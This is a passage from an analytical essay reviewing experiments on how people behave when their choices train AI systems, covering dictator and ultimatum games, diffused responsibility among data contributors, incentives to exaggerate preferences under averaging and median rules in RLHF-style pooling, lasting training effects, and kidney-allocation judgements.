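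The calculations in the previous part assumed that dictators cared only about average payoffs, so risk aversion could still explain some of the change in Offspring Switch. But in a selfish dictator, risk aversion should raise the apparent β and lower the apparent α. When she is ahead, Y usually raises the lower payoff that a swap would give her, so choosing Y works as insurance. When she is behind, a swap would give her the higher payoff. Y often raises that payoff further and lowers what she gets without a swap, which makes her earnings riskier.

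The 30 games allow a check on this, because the dictator was ahead under both options in ten of them, behind under both in another ten, and in the other ten her choice decided who was ahead. The next table shows how many times out of ten a selfish dictator in Offspring Switch would take Y if she judged each payment separately, and how often the real dictators took it. In the table, "strong risk aversion" means a ρ of 2, on the scale where 0.5 gives the square root.

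| | Ahead | Depends on her choice | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no risk aversion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Selfish, square-root utility | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Selfish, strong risk aversion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Real dictators in Offspring | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Real dictators in Offspring Switch | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

With moderate risk aversion, a selfish dictator takes Y in six games out of 30, the same number as without it, but she takes it once more when ahead and once less when behind. With strong risk aversion, she becomes much more generous when ahead, which could explain the real dictators' choices in those games. But the real dictators also took Y more often when they were behind, where risk aversion should have made them take it less often. Risk aversion may therefore explain part of the rise in β, but it explains the rise in α poorly.

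A ρ of 2 is plausible. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, asked people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries, and found a median between 2 and 3. But Kim and colleagues' median of about 0.45 came from choices over small sums, which are closer to the stakes in Frankfurt.

Klockmann and colleagues consider a related explanation from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. Anxious dictators might have treated the swap as more likely than it was, or given too much weight to what they could lose by it. The researchers doubt this, because a swap would often have benefited the dictator. The explanation also fits the size of the estimates poorly, since even a selfish dictator who was certain of a swap would put a weight of only 0.2 on the receiver's payoff in Offspring Switch. If she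 feared a swap only when it would cost her money, the fear would raise β and leave α unchanged.

Other experiments suggest that a veil does more than make people cautious. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010) found that people chose more equal distributions behind a veil than in front of it. Many did so partly to insure themselves and partly because they preferred equality as impartial judges. Only a minority chose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

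*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to principles for AI in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to greater attention to fairness and report that attitudes to risk did not drive it. Their participants chose a general principle for an AI system, whereas the Frankfurt dictators chose between amounts of money, and the algorithm had to infer the principle from those choices.

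The preference for larger totals in Frankfurt also has a precedent. In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel let people choose between a selfish action, a costly action that increased the total and a costly action that reduced it. People increased the total in 64 percent of choices when they were uncertain about their role, whereas 69 percent of choices were selfish when they were certain of it. A selfish person with an even chance of receiving either share expects to receive more when the total is larger, so the choices made under uncertainty do not require concern for others.

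Researchers can separate risk aversion from dislike of inequality by measuring both in the same people. Carlsson and colleagues did this and found that most people would pay to live in a more equal society, even after accounting for their attitude to risk. They also found that more risk-averse people tend to dislike inequality more (cited in Ferrer i Carbonell and Ramos, 2019). That correlation makes it risky for a system to correct everyone's choices by the same average amount. The Frankfurt questionnaire asked about age, studies, spending and trust in AI, but not about risk. If each dictator had also chosen between gambles over her own money with the same payoffs as the splits, the researchers could have removed the effect of her caution from her apparent generosity.

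### Whether the future pair mattered

Klockmann and colleagues interpret the choices in Offspring Switch as showing a sense of responsibility towards the next generation, which appears only when people could be harmed themselves. The evidence for this responsibility has to come from the comparison with Switch, where a swap was possible but there was no future pair. The comparison with Offspring cannot show it, because both groups had a future pair.

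Offspring Switch dictators chose X about 5 percentage points less often than Switch dictators, and about 10 points less often when interests conflicted. Their α was twice as high, and their β was almost the same. Klockmann and colleagues argue that selfish dictators would have done the reverse, since the swap affected a smaller part of earnings in Offspring Switch. For a selfish person, α and β should both have been 0.15 lower.

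This is a good argument if the difference is real, but the statistical evidence is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the differences in α and in the share of selfish choices in games of conflict were significant only at the 10 percent level. The other two differences were not significant.

The future pair was not the only difference between the treatments. Offspring Switch dictators also expected an additional, later payment, and faced a coin toss over that payment instead of over the 31st decision. A closer comparison would give the current pair the same delayed payment and coin toss, but base the payment on a further decision the algorithm makes for that pair. If dictators were still more generous when the algorithm's decision affected strangers, concern for the strangers would be the natural explanation.

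Dictators' decision times don't settle the question. They averaged 13.9 seconds per choice in Offspring Switch and 9.9 in Offspring, including a compulsory three-second wait. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty leads people to step back from their immediate interests and consider the wider situation. But a dictator would also need more time to work out what a coin toss over half of someone else's payoff is worth to her.

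### Every group knew about the training

The study cannot show whether people choose differently because they know that they are training an algorithm. All 161 dictators had read a description of the random forest before their first choice, and each had correctly answered a question about where its training data came from. The five groups differed in who would bear the consequences of the training. If merely knowing about the training made people more generous or more careful, it would have done so in every group, and comparisons between the groups would not reveal it. Measuring this effect requires a group that is not told about any training. An experiment with ultimatum games included such a group.

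The closest available comparison is with the Zurich students, who played similar games without an algorithm. Their α was 0.08, as in the Frankfurt Baseline, but their β was 0.26, lower than the Baseline's 0.395. Training the algorithm could have made the Frankfurt dictators more generous when ahead, but the difference could also be because the receiver had done the same work as the dictator for the points, because the experiments were ten years apart, or because they used different sets of games.

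Each Frankfurt dictator was also the only source of data for her own pair's decision, and supplied half of the data for the future pair's. Klockmann and colleagues argue that if people ignore the consequences for outsiders even when they have this much influence, they are unlikely to consider them when their choices are a tiny part of the data. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) directly tested the effect of supplying a smaller share of the data in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*.

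## One algorithm trained by many people

A system that serves many people usually learns from all of them, so each person supplies only a small part of its training data. In their companion experiment, Klockmann and colleagues kept the 30 games and the random forest but varied how much each dictator's choices affected the algorithm, which they call pivotality.

### Four levels of influence

The Full Pivotality group is the earlier Baseline, in which each dictator was the only source of data for her pair's algorithm. In Shared Pivotality, each dictator supplied half of the data and a dictator from an earlier session supplied the rest. The earlier pair was also paid according to the algorithm's decision, at half the value. In No Pivotality, the algorithm was trained on each dictator's 30 choices together with those of 99 earlier dictators.

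When a dictator has less influence on the algorithm, her own earnings also depend less on what she teaches it. Klockmann and colleagues thought she might choose more selfishly to make up for that. To separate this motive from responsibility, they added the Full Pivotality-Others treatment. In this treatment, each dictator alone trained an algorithm that decided for another pair, while someone else's choices trained the algorithm that decided for her own pair.

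| Treatment | Dictators | Her share of the data for her own pair | X in all games | X when interests conflict | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 100% | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 50% | 77.3% | 80.1% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 1% | 79.2% | 80.3% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 0% (100% for another pair) | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.05 | 0.38 |

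Dictators who shared the training chose more selfishly. When ahead of the receiver, the average dictator in Full Pivotality would give up about 65 points for the receiver to gain 100, compared with about 33 in the two groups with diluted influence. Dictators who trained an algorithm only for strangers chose much like those who trained one for themselves.

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people felt less responsible and used this as an excuse. They compare it to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others could do so. Incentives do not explain the result well, because if the algorithm copies a dictator's choices, its decision scales up both people's payoffs, so her preferred option stays the same. The most direct test compares Full Pivotality-Others with No Pivotality, because almost none of the dictator's own money depends on her teaching in either. Based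 on the published standard errors, the difference between them, about 8 points in all games and 12 in games of conflict, is significant at the 5 percent level.

### How strong the evidence is

The groups were small, and the p-values are not adjusted for multiple tests. If we correct for the three comparisons with Full Pivotality, only the differences in games of conflict remain significant at the 5 percent level. The groups also differed in their share of economics students, who chose X about 6 points more often than others and made up 34 percent of participants in Full Pivotality but about half in the two diluted groups. Adjusting for field of study, gender, age and semester shrinks the differences across all games from 8.9 to 6.5 points for No Pivotality and from 7.0 to 5.9 for Shared Pivotality, and leaves them significant only at the 10 percent level.

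The earlier treatments offer some support for this. Across the two experiments, four groups had sole control over some pair's decision and faced no swap of payoffs. They took X in 70 to 73 percent of games, while both diluted groups took it in more than 77 percent. The fall in α is less convincing, since the earlier Offspring group had an α of −0.04 even though it fully controlled its own pair's decision.

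Surprisingly, supplying half of the data had about the same effect as supplying 1 percent. If dictators had weighed how much difference their choices made, the Shared Pivotality group should have fallen in between. Perhaps knowing that somebody else is also responsible is enough to produce this effect.

The dictators' beliefs are weaker evidence on this than Klockmann and colleagues suggest. All dictators outside Full Pivotality guessed what an algorithm trained on the other dictators' choices would do in three games. They chose X about 9 percentage points more often for each additional selfish decision they expected. The link was weakest in No Pivotality, at 5 points, and strongest in Full Pivotality-Others, at 13.5. Klockmann and colleagues infer from this difference that people without influence don't need others' selfishness as an excuse, but the difference is not significant at the 5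 percent level. The dictators also guessed after choosing, so they may have assumed that others were like them.

Pooling also affected how well the forest predicted each dictator's held-back choices. (The last column follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall.)

| Training data | Forest's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting X |
|---|---|---|
| Her own choices (Full Pivotality) | 84% | 70% |
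| Hers and one other dictator's | 77% | 81% |
| Hers and 99 other dictators' | 86% | 80% |

Adding one stranger's choices to the training data made the forest perform worse than a rule that involves no learning. Half of the data then came from someone whose preferences might be quite different, whereas the choices of a hundred people at least average out to those of a typical person.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) published a later version in the *European Economic Review* as *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*. In the abstract, they keep the main conclusion, rule out effects on outsiders as the cause, and add that diffused responsibility led to algorithms "favoring selfish decisions". This may well happen in other games, but the average weights of the working paper's four groups, like those of the earlier five, lead to X in every decision the algorithm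 could face.

### The incentive to exaggerate

A person with little influence might also do the opposite of giving up, and overstate her view to make it count. Suppose a system adopts the average β of ten people. Nine of them average 0.5, and the tenth wants the system to use 0.3. If she simply behaves like someone with a β of 0.3, the average is 0.48. To bring it down to 0.3, she has to behave as if her β were b, where:

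(9 × 0.5 + b) / 10 = 0.3, so b = −1.5

Someone with a β of −1.5 would give up 60 points to take 100 away from a person who already has less. The tenth person cares about others, but she would have to act spitefully to get the system she wants. She could act less spitefully if the system will only ever choose between a split of 800 and 200 and a split of 600 and 500. Any average β below 0.4 would then give her the option she prefers, and she can achieve that by acting as if her β were just under −0.5.

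Now suppose the system uses the median, and the other nine have βs of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and so on up to 0.70. With ten people there are two middle values, and this system takes the lower one.

| β she acts on | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| −1.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Under the median rule she gains nothing by exaggerating. She is already below the middle, so moving further down changes nothing, and the only way she can change the result is to push it up, away from 0.3. (If the system took the halfway point between the two middle values, people close to the middle could still gain a little.)

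This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite value and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Hervé Moulin proved the general result in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). Among rules that use only people's favourite values and treat everyone alike, the ones that nobody can manipulate are those that take the median of the reported values together with some fixed values chosen in advance.

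The condition is reasonable for β. Each choice between two splits has a dividing line, like the 0.4 above, and a system makes the wrong choice for a person whenever that line falls between its β and hers. As the system's β moves away from hers, more lines fall between them and it makes more mistakes. But the guarantee does not cover someone who prefers both 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.3, as a person might if she thinks a system should either be properly fair or not be presented as fair.

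Exaggerating can also cost people money if they are paid for their training choices. A person who wants a more generous system must give away points to influence it. A person who wants a more selfish system earns extra points by acting as if her β were 0, and starts losing points only when she acts as if it were negative.

### Pooled training as a vote

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train a single model on the pooled comparisons. The developers don't explicitly average people's β values, so it isn't obvious how much influence each person has on the model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

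They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the options, as in the equations for α and β. They summarise a trained model by its impact, a list of numbers showing how far its choices favour each feature, averaged over the questions it will face. A person's benefit from the model is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. Because the benefit is a simple sum, results from voting theory apply.

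Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, pooled training benefits each person exactly as much, on average, as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery randomly picks one of the people who labelled it and answers as that person would. Someone who supplied 1 percent of the labels for every question therefore has a 1 percent chance of deciding each answer in this lottery.

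Whether people can gain by exaggerating their preferences depends on how consistently they choose. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, each label is a vote for one side, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. If people choose with some randomness, how often they choose each option also reveals how strongly they prefer it, and they can exaggerate that strength.

The person with a β of 0.2 prefers 800 and 200 to 600 and 500. With a σ of 0.01, she picks 800 and 200 73 percent of the time. If she is one of ten people who label equally often, she can raise the lottery's chance of picking that option by 2.7 percentage points by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that acting as if all her preferences were stronger always helps her, however much she already exaggerates them.

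This exaggeration is much milder than acting on a β of −1.5. She never has to choose an option she dislikes, and her influence cannot exceed her share of the labels. But it does harm when everybody exaggerates, because the system stops learning how strongly anyone feels. If nine people prefer one answer by 10 points each and the tenth prefers the other by 200, the second answer has the higher total benefit, but the lottery picks the first answer 90 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases the lottery can lose almost all of the benefit the best model would provide.

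They also calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, using a lottery in which each person has an equal chance and always chooses according to her estimated preferences.

| Subject of the choices | Share of the best total benefit lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 16% |
| Which language-model response is better | 26% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 42% |

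The loss was smaller where people agreed more. These figures depend on the assumption that more consistent choices reflect stronger feelings, so a person who answers carefully counts as caring more than one who answers carelessly. They also depend on the recorded choices being sincere, so they cannot show whether people exaggerate in practice.

A median can limit manipulation here too. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Kleine Buening and colleagues, who estimate each labeller's preferences separately and combine the estimates with a median. The result is approximately protected against misreporting.

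### Caring less or exaggerating

The evidence that people care less is modest but experimental, while the case for exaggeration rests on proofs that people would benefit from it. The Frankfurt data also allow a rough check for exaggeration. If dictators with diluted influence had overstated their views, the generous ones should have become more generous and the selfish ones more selfish. Instead, their choices became more alike. The standard deviation of the share of X choices was about 17 points in Full Pivotality, 13 in No Pivotality and just over 10 in Shared Pivotality. This doesn't rule out exaggeration, since dictators who all wanted a more selfish algorithm would have exaggerated in the same direction, and those who already chose X nearly every time had little room to choose it more often.

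The experiment also gave people few reasons to exaggerate. A dictator in No Pivotality supplied 1 percent of the data for a single decision about her own pair. A labeller who supplies 1 percent of the data for a system that makes 10,000 decisions has, by the logic of the lottery, as much influence as if she made 100 of them alone. She might take that responsibility seriously, or she might try harder to shift the result. Exaggeration seems most likely when people care about the result, understand how the system combines their data, know roughly what others want, and lose little by misstating their views.

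Caring less about the algorithm need not make people more selfish. In Frankfurt, a dictator who stopped thinking about the algorithm could still gain money from option X, so an average β would be too low. Someone who rates responses for a fixed wage gains nothing by favouring either one, so if she stops caring she will probably just answer less carefully, which would make the average β noisier but not too low.

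A median rule protects against exaggeration but could make indifference worse. In the example with ten people, the person who wants 0.3 cannot move the result closer to 0.3. If she realises this, she has little reason to think about the system when she chooses, and if she earns money from her training choices, she may as well choose the options that pay her more.

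## People who reject unfair offers knowing that it trains an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) ran two online experiments with the ultimatum game, reported in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. They compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who had heard nothing about training, a comparison that Klockmann and colleagues could not make.

Lauren Treiman got the idea from her own social media feed. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, she deliberately swipes past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. Her swipes are better evidence of what she wants the feed to become than of what she would watch if no algorithm were learning from her.

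### Training an AI to make offers

Everyone in the two experiments played the responder for 24 rounds. In each round, a partner offered the responder between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from people in a separate experiment. Treiman and colleagues counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair.

In Experiment 1, a group of 110 people was told that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. In every round, these trainers saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The 103 people in the control group were also told about a follow-up session, but not about training, and saw no webcam.

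The trainers rejected more of the unfair offers, while the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers, so the two groups' rejection rates overlapped considerably. Given the group sizes, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations.

Rejecting an offer cost very little. The computer drew one round at the end and paid 5 percent of what the responder had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost her 15 cents, and only if the computer drew that round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers earned 5 cents less on average than someone who accepted them all.

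Even a selfish person might have paid that price, treating the additional rejections as an investment, because the rate rose to 15 percent in the follow-up session. If the AI made half of the offers there and training raised its average offer by $1, a responder who accepted everything would earn 7.5 cents more.

Experiment 2 removed this motive for one group. Treiman and colleagues told 127 people that they would later meet the AI they were training, and told another 107 that only other participants would meet it. A control group of 101 again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. The two training groups did not differ significantly, although the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. This time the trainers also accepted fewer fair offers, mainly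 because they rejected more offers of $4.

### What a system would infer from the rejections

In the two-person utility function, rejecting an offer has a utility of 0, so each offer has its own threshold for α, the weight a person puts on getting less than the other. A person whose α is above that threshold rejects the offer.

| Offer out of $10 | Value of accepting | She rejects if α is below |
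|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 + 8α | −0.13 |
| $2 | 2 + 6α | −0.33 |
| $3 | 3 + 4α | −0.75 |
| $4 | 4 + 2α | −2 |

A system that assumed the trainers' rejections reflected their usual preferences would infer that they were more envious than the control group. Suppose a woman with an α of −0.05 would normally accept an offer of $2, but rejects it to train the AI. The system infers an α below −0.33, say −0.4. Later it has to choose one of two options on her behalf: 500 points for her and 900 for another person, or 470 for her and 600 for the other person. It picks the second option, although she would have picked the first, so she gets 30 fewer points and the other person gets 300 fewer.

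The rejected $4 offers are even harder to explain by envy. Someone with an α of −2 would give up $2 to take $3 away from a person who has more than she does, and hardly anyone is that hostile to strangers. More likely, some trainers were following a rule about what a proposer ought to offer, which α cannot capture.

### The experiments of 2024 and 2025

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis. Across the experiments, people who knew they were training an AI changed their behaviour, whether or not they could benefit from the result.

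The researchers also ran a version without the webcam icon on the trainers' screens, and GovTech reports that the trainers still gave up money to make the AI fairer. TRIADS, the data-science institute at the university that funded the project, describes another version in which the trainers knew that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. The results were again very similar.

The most important addition was a return session, which the researchers used to see what happens when training ends. In 2023 the follow-up session had served mainly to give people a reason to care about the AI. This time, participants came back two or three days after the first session, learned that their responses would no longer train an AI, and played the ultimatum game again. Those who had trained the AI in the first session kept rejecting unfair offers as they had before. Treiman and colleagues conclude that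 the new way of playing had become habitual, though the first session had taken only about five minutes.

In all of these experiments, the AI was learning to make offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people instead trained an AI to respond to offers, and a comparison group again knew nothing about the training. In a follow-up session, the AI would respond to offers made either by the trainers themselves or by other participants.

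This change reverses the selfish strategy. If the AI learns to accept $1, a trainer can later propose to keep $9, but if it learns to reject anything under $4, she can keep $6 at most. A selfish trainer who will face her own AI should therefore accept every low offer, because she earns money now and makes the AI easier to exploit later. In three experiments, the trainers rejected unfair offers anyway.

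Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is good evidence that the trainers were not maximising their earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone may decide after careful thought that an AI ought to turn down unfair offers. A more direct test would force some trainers to answer quickly and others to wait. If rejecting is merely the intuitive response, extra time should make people reject less often.

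### Later gain, returned favours and a fair AI

The hope of earning more later could explain why people rejected unfair offers in Experiment 1. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told TRIADS that these people were giving up a little money now to make more later. But that hope cannot explain why people trained an AI for others in Experiment 2, or why they taught an AI responder to reject the low offers they might later want to make themselves.

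A trainer in Experiment 2 might still have expected a favour in return, since everybody gets better offers if everybody trains a fair AI for somebody else. Treiman and colleagues raised this possibility and proposed a version with no later session, so that nobody could return the favour. The version in which nobody would meet the AI is nearly the same test. Its similar results are evidence against both explanations, later gain and returned favours, provided that participants believed what they read.

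That version also poses a problem for the explanation the researchers preferred in 2023, that people want AI to treat others fairly. If nobody will ever receive an offer from the AI, its fairness benefits nobody. The trainers may have assumed someone outside the study would use it, or they may think an AI should be fair regardless of whom it meets. Otherwise, they were not thinking about the AI's later behaviour. By 2024 Kool considered this last explanation quite possible. He told WashU that the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

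It is also unclear what the trainers thought their rejections would teach the AI. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants in the 2023 experiments how the AI would learn, and they point out that it could have been learning to make as much money as possible for itself, to leave the responder with as little as possible, or to make fair offers. The same rejections would have very different effects in each case.

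| What the AI is trying to do | Its offer if she accepts everything | Its offer if she rejects everything below $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible | $1 | $4 |
| Leave the responder with as little as possible | $1 | Any amount below $4, so that she rejects it and gets nothing |
| Make offers that the responder treats as fair | Any amount | $4 or more |

An AI of the second kind would use her standards against her. The trainers who rejected low offers to make the AI fairer must have assumed that it worked in one of the other two ways. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt if they knew more, and might reject even more offers from an AI they knew was maximising its own earnings.

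People also have motives other than fairness when they train AI. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay's users gave up only their time, while the responders who taught fairness gave up money, though very little. The researchers cite earlier studies in which people accepted more unfair offers when the stakes were higher, so these experiments don't show that people would turn down $200 out of $1,000 to improve an AI.

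### Being watched and guessing the purpose

People often behave better when they think someone is watching. In the 2023 experiments, only the trainers saw a webcam icon, and they saw it in every round, so the icon alone could have made them stricter about fairness. The version without the icon rules out that explanation.

It doesn't completely rule out observation as an explanation. People who know that an AI is learning from their choices also know that those choices are being recorded, even without a picture of a camera. The researchers recorded the control group's choices too, but did not remind people of it. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell one group that somebody will review each of their choices and that no AI will learn from them. If this group rejected as many unfair offers as the trainers, the training itself would not explain why trainers reject more of them than the control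 group does.

Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Someone who reads "Offer used to train AI" next to a proposal to give her $2 out of $10 can easily tell that the study is about fairness. Each participant saw only one set of instructions, and in 2023 the researchers excluded seven people who had refreshed the page and seen a second set. The hypothesis was therefore harder to guess, because participants could not tell which behaviour the researchers were comparing with theirs, but they might still have tried to look like responsible teachers of the AI.

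If trainers had rejected offers only because the instructions seemed to call for it, they should have rejected fewer in the return session, once the researchers had announced that training was over. They didn't, which counts against the idea that they were simply following instructions, although trainers who wanted to make a good impression may have kept rejecting offers to look consistent.

In both 2023 experiments, responders accepted offers from the AI about as often as offers from people, whereas most earlier studies had found that people tolerate unfair offers more readily from machines. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers, who appeared only as anonymous silhouettes, provoked little emotion, and that people take less notice of their partner online. If the responders hardly distinguished a person from a program, they seem to have been judging the offers, and anger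 at a particular proposer probably explains few of the additional rejections.

The best-fitting explanation is that knowing about the training makes people apply a standard of fairness more strictly, mostly without working out who will gain from it. It is still unclear whether they do this because they want a fair AI or because they feel that their choices are being recorded.

### When the change outlasts the training

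A developer could correct for a bias that disappears when training ends by letting people train the system, telling them that training is over, having them face the same choices again and using the second set of answers. If the bias lasts, this procedure fails, and the failure is hard to notice. Suppose a person normally rejects 4 of the 12 unfair offers but rejects 7 while she trains an AI. If she still rejects 7 afterwards, the developer would see no difference between the two sets and could wrongly conclude that training had not changed her choices.

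| Unfair offers rejected | If the change is passing | If the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Before she hears about training | 4 | 4 |
| While she trains the AI | 7 | 7 |
| After training has ended | 4 | 7 |
| Training effect that the developer calculates from the last two sessions | 3 | 0 |

In the last column, both sessions contain the same bias, so the developer finds no difference between them and wrongly concludes that she has measured the person's ordinary behaviour. Collecting more data would only make her more confident in the wrong number.

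A researcher could avoid this by observing people before she mentions training, but she has to do it the first time, because people can't unlearn that their choices train an AI. People who have already trained one system may bring the changed behaviour to the next. If a former trainer later uses a different app that learns from his choices, the app would learn from the rejections he adopted to teach the first AI, even if he doesn't want to teach the app anything.

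Comparing trainers with a control group that isn't told its choices will train an AI shows how much this knowledge changes rejections on average, but a system that acts for individuals requires an estimate for each person. If trainers reject three more offers on average, subtracting three from everyone's total would give four for a person who would have rejected seven anyway.

Developers may not be able to keep people uninformed either. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, note that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and obtain explicit consent for it. They argue that disclosure may change how people behave and that those who consent may differ from those who refuse. A developer who follows such rules may then have no uninformed group for comparison, and the people who refuse are a poor substitute if they already differed from those who consented.

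The training effect can also make a system perform worse when its trainers behave well. Treiman gave GovTech the example of people who drive with special care because their driving trains a self-driving car. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often rush through yellow lights, a car trained only on careful driving might be more dangerous than one trained on how people there usually drive.

"Habit" may be the wrong word. Psychologists normally use it for responses that have become automatic through repetition, and 24 choices in five minutes are not much repetition. A former trainer might remember rejecting low offers and do it again to be consistent. She might have decided, while thinking about what an AI should offer, that she shouldn't accept $2 from anyone. Or, if she expected to meet the AI she had trained, she might resent getting the same low offers after giving up money to prevent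 them. These explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere. A habit of pressing "reject" should not affect how she divides money in a dictator game, but a new conviction about fairness probably would. Knowing whether such a conviction lasts would not settle whether a developer should treat it as the person's own.

### Taking over a teacher's dislike of inequality

Applying someone else's standard of fairness can also change what people do with their own money. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) showed this with a three-phase ultimatum game in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*. No AI was involved, and the participants learned another person's preferences instead of teaching their own.

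In the first phase, 200 participants accepted or rejected offers for themselves. The offers ranged from a 90:10 split, in which the proposer kept 90 cents and the participant got 10, to a 10:90 split. In the second phase, they decided on behalf of another receiver, the Teacher. These decisions did not affect their own earnings. After each one, they learned whether the Teacher would have accepted the offer, and sometimes how fair the Teacher thought it was. In the third phase, they played for themselves again.

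Half of the participants had a Teacher who usually rejected splits that gave her less than the proposer. The other half had a Teacher who also rejected splits that gave her more. The table shows how the share of offers that participants rejected for themselves changed from the first phase to the third.

| Split (proposer : participant) | Teacher who minds getting less | Teacher who minds any inequality |
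|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | +18 points | +14 points |
| 70:30 | +14 points | +12 points |
| 50:50 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 30:70 | No significant change | +9 points |
| 10:90 | No significant change | +12 points |

The last two rows are surprising because people rarely reject an offer that favours them. Only participants whose Teacher objected to such offers began to reject more of them. These participants' fairness ratings of the offers also fell, by about half a point for 30:70 and three quarters of a point for 10:90, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

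The utility function for two people does not explain this behaviour well. Accepting a 10:90 split is worth 90 − 80β to the participant, which is negative only if β, her weight when ahead, is above 1.125. For a 30:70 split, β would have to be above 1.75. Either weight would mean that she placed a negative value on her own money. As with the rejected $4 offers, it is easier to believe that participants had adopted a rule, here that very unequal splits are wrong whoever benefits.

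Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how participants learned from the Teacher's feedback. A model in which participants learned a separate response to each split fit less well than one in which they inferred how strongly the Teacher disliked getting less or more than the other player. The second model used two parameters like those of Fehr and Schmidt, one for each dislike. The participants were in effect doing value learning themselves, and some of the preferences they inferred then appeared in their own choices.

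The evidence is stronger for generous offers than for stingy ones. Both Teachers rejected splits that left them with less, so practice alone could have made participants stricter about those. The two Teachers differed on splits in the participants' favour, and so did the participants. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, a later version of the study, reports that the proposers were fictitious and the offers fixed in advance, so kinder or meaner proposers cannot explain the difference.

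These participants may also have guessed the study's purpose. They had just received repeated feedback about which offers to reject, and some may have kept following it in the third phase because they thought the experimenters expected them to. That phase was part of the same task, so it cannot show whether the change would have lasted two or three days, as it did among the former trainers.

People who rate a language model's responses under a developer's written guidelines are in a rather similar position, because they judge on behalf of someone else and find out when their judgements differ from what the developer wants. If they adopt some of the developer's standards, as Zhang and colleagues' participants did, a survey of their own preferences after a few weeks of work would partly measure the guidelines.

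## Learning how to allocate kidneys from people's judgements

In most of the games so far, the person choosing had some of her own money at stake. Someone who decides which of two strangers should get a kidney has nothing to gain either way, so an observer can learn which facts about a patient she thinks should count, and how much, without having to separate her concern for others from her self-interest.

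Researchers have studied this most closely for kidney exchanges. Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. An exchange lets such pairs swap, so that Ann's donor gives to Ben and Ben's donor gives to Ann. Loops of three or four pairs are also possible. All the operations in a loop must happen at once, because otherwise a donor could back out after his own patient had received a kidney, so exchanges keep loops short. Finding the largest set of swaps in a big pool is too hard by hand, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms.

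Several sets of swaps are often equally large, and the algorithm's choice between them depends on technical details of the software. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses ordinary people's moral judgements to break these ties.

### From pairwise choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that should affect who gets a kidney and four that should not. Age was the most popular (80 people for, 10 against), followed by health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). They dropped everything less popular than these three, including having dependents, which came fourth (18 and 5). The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

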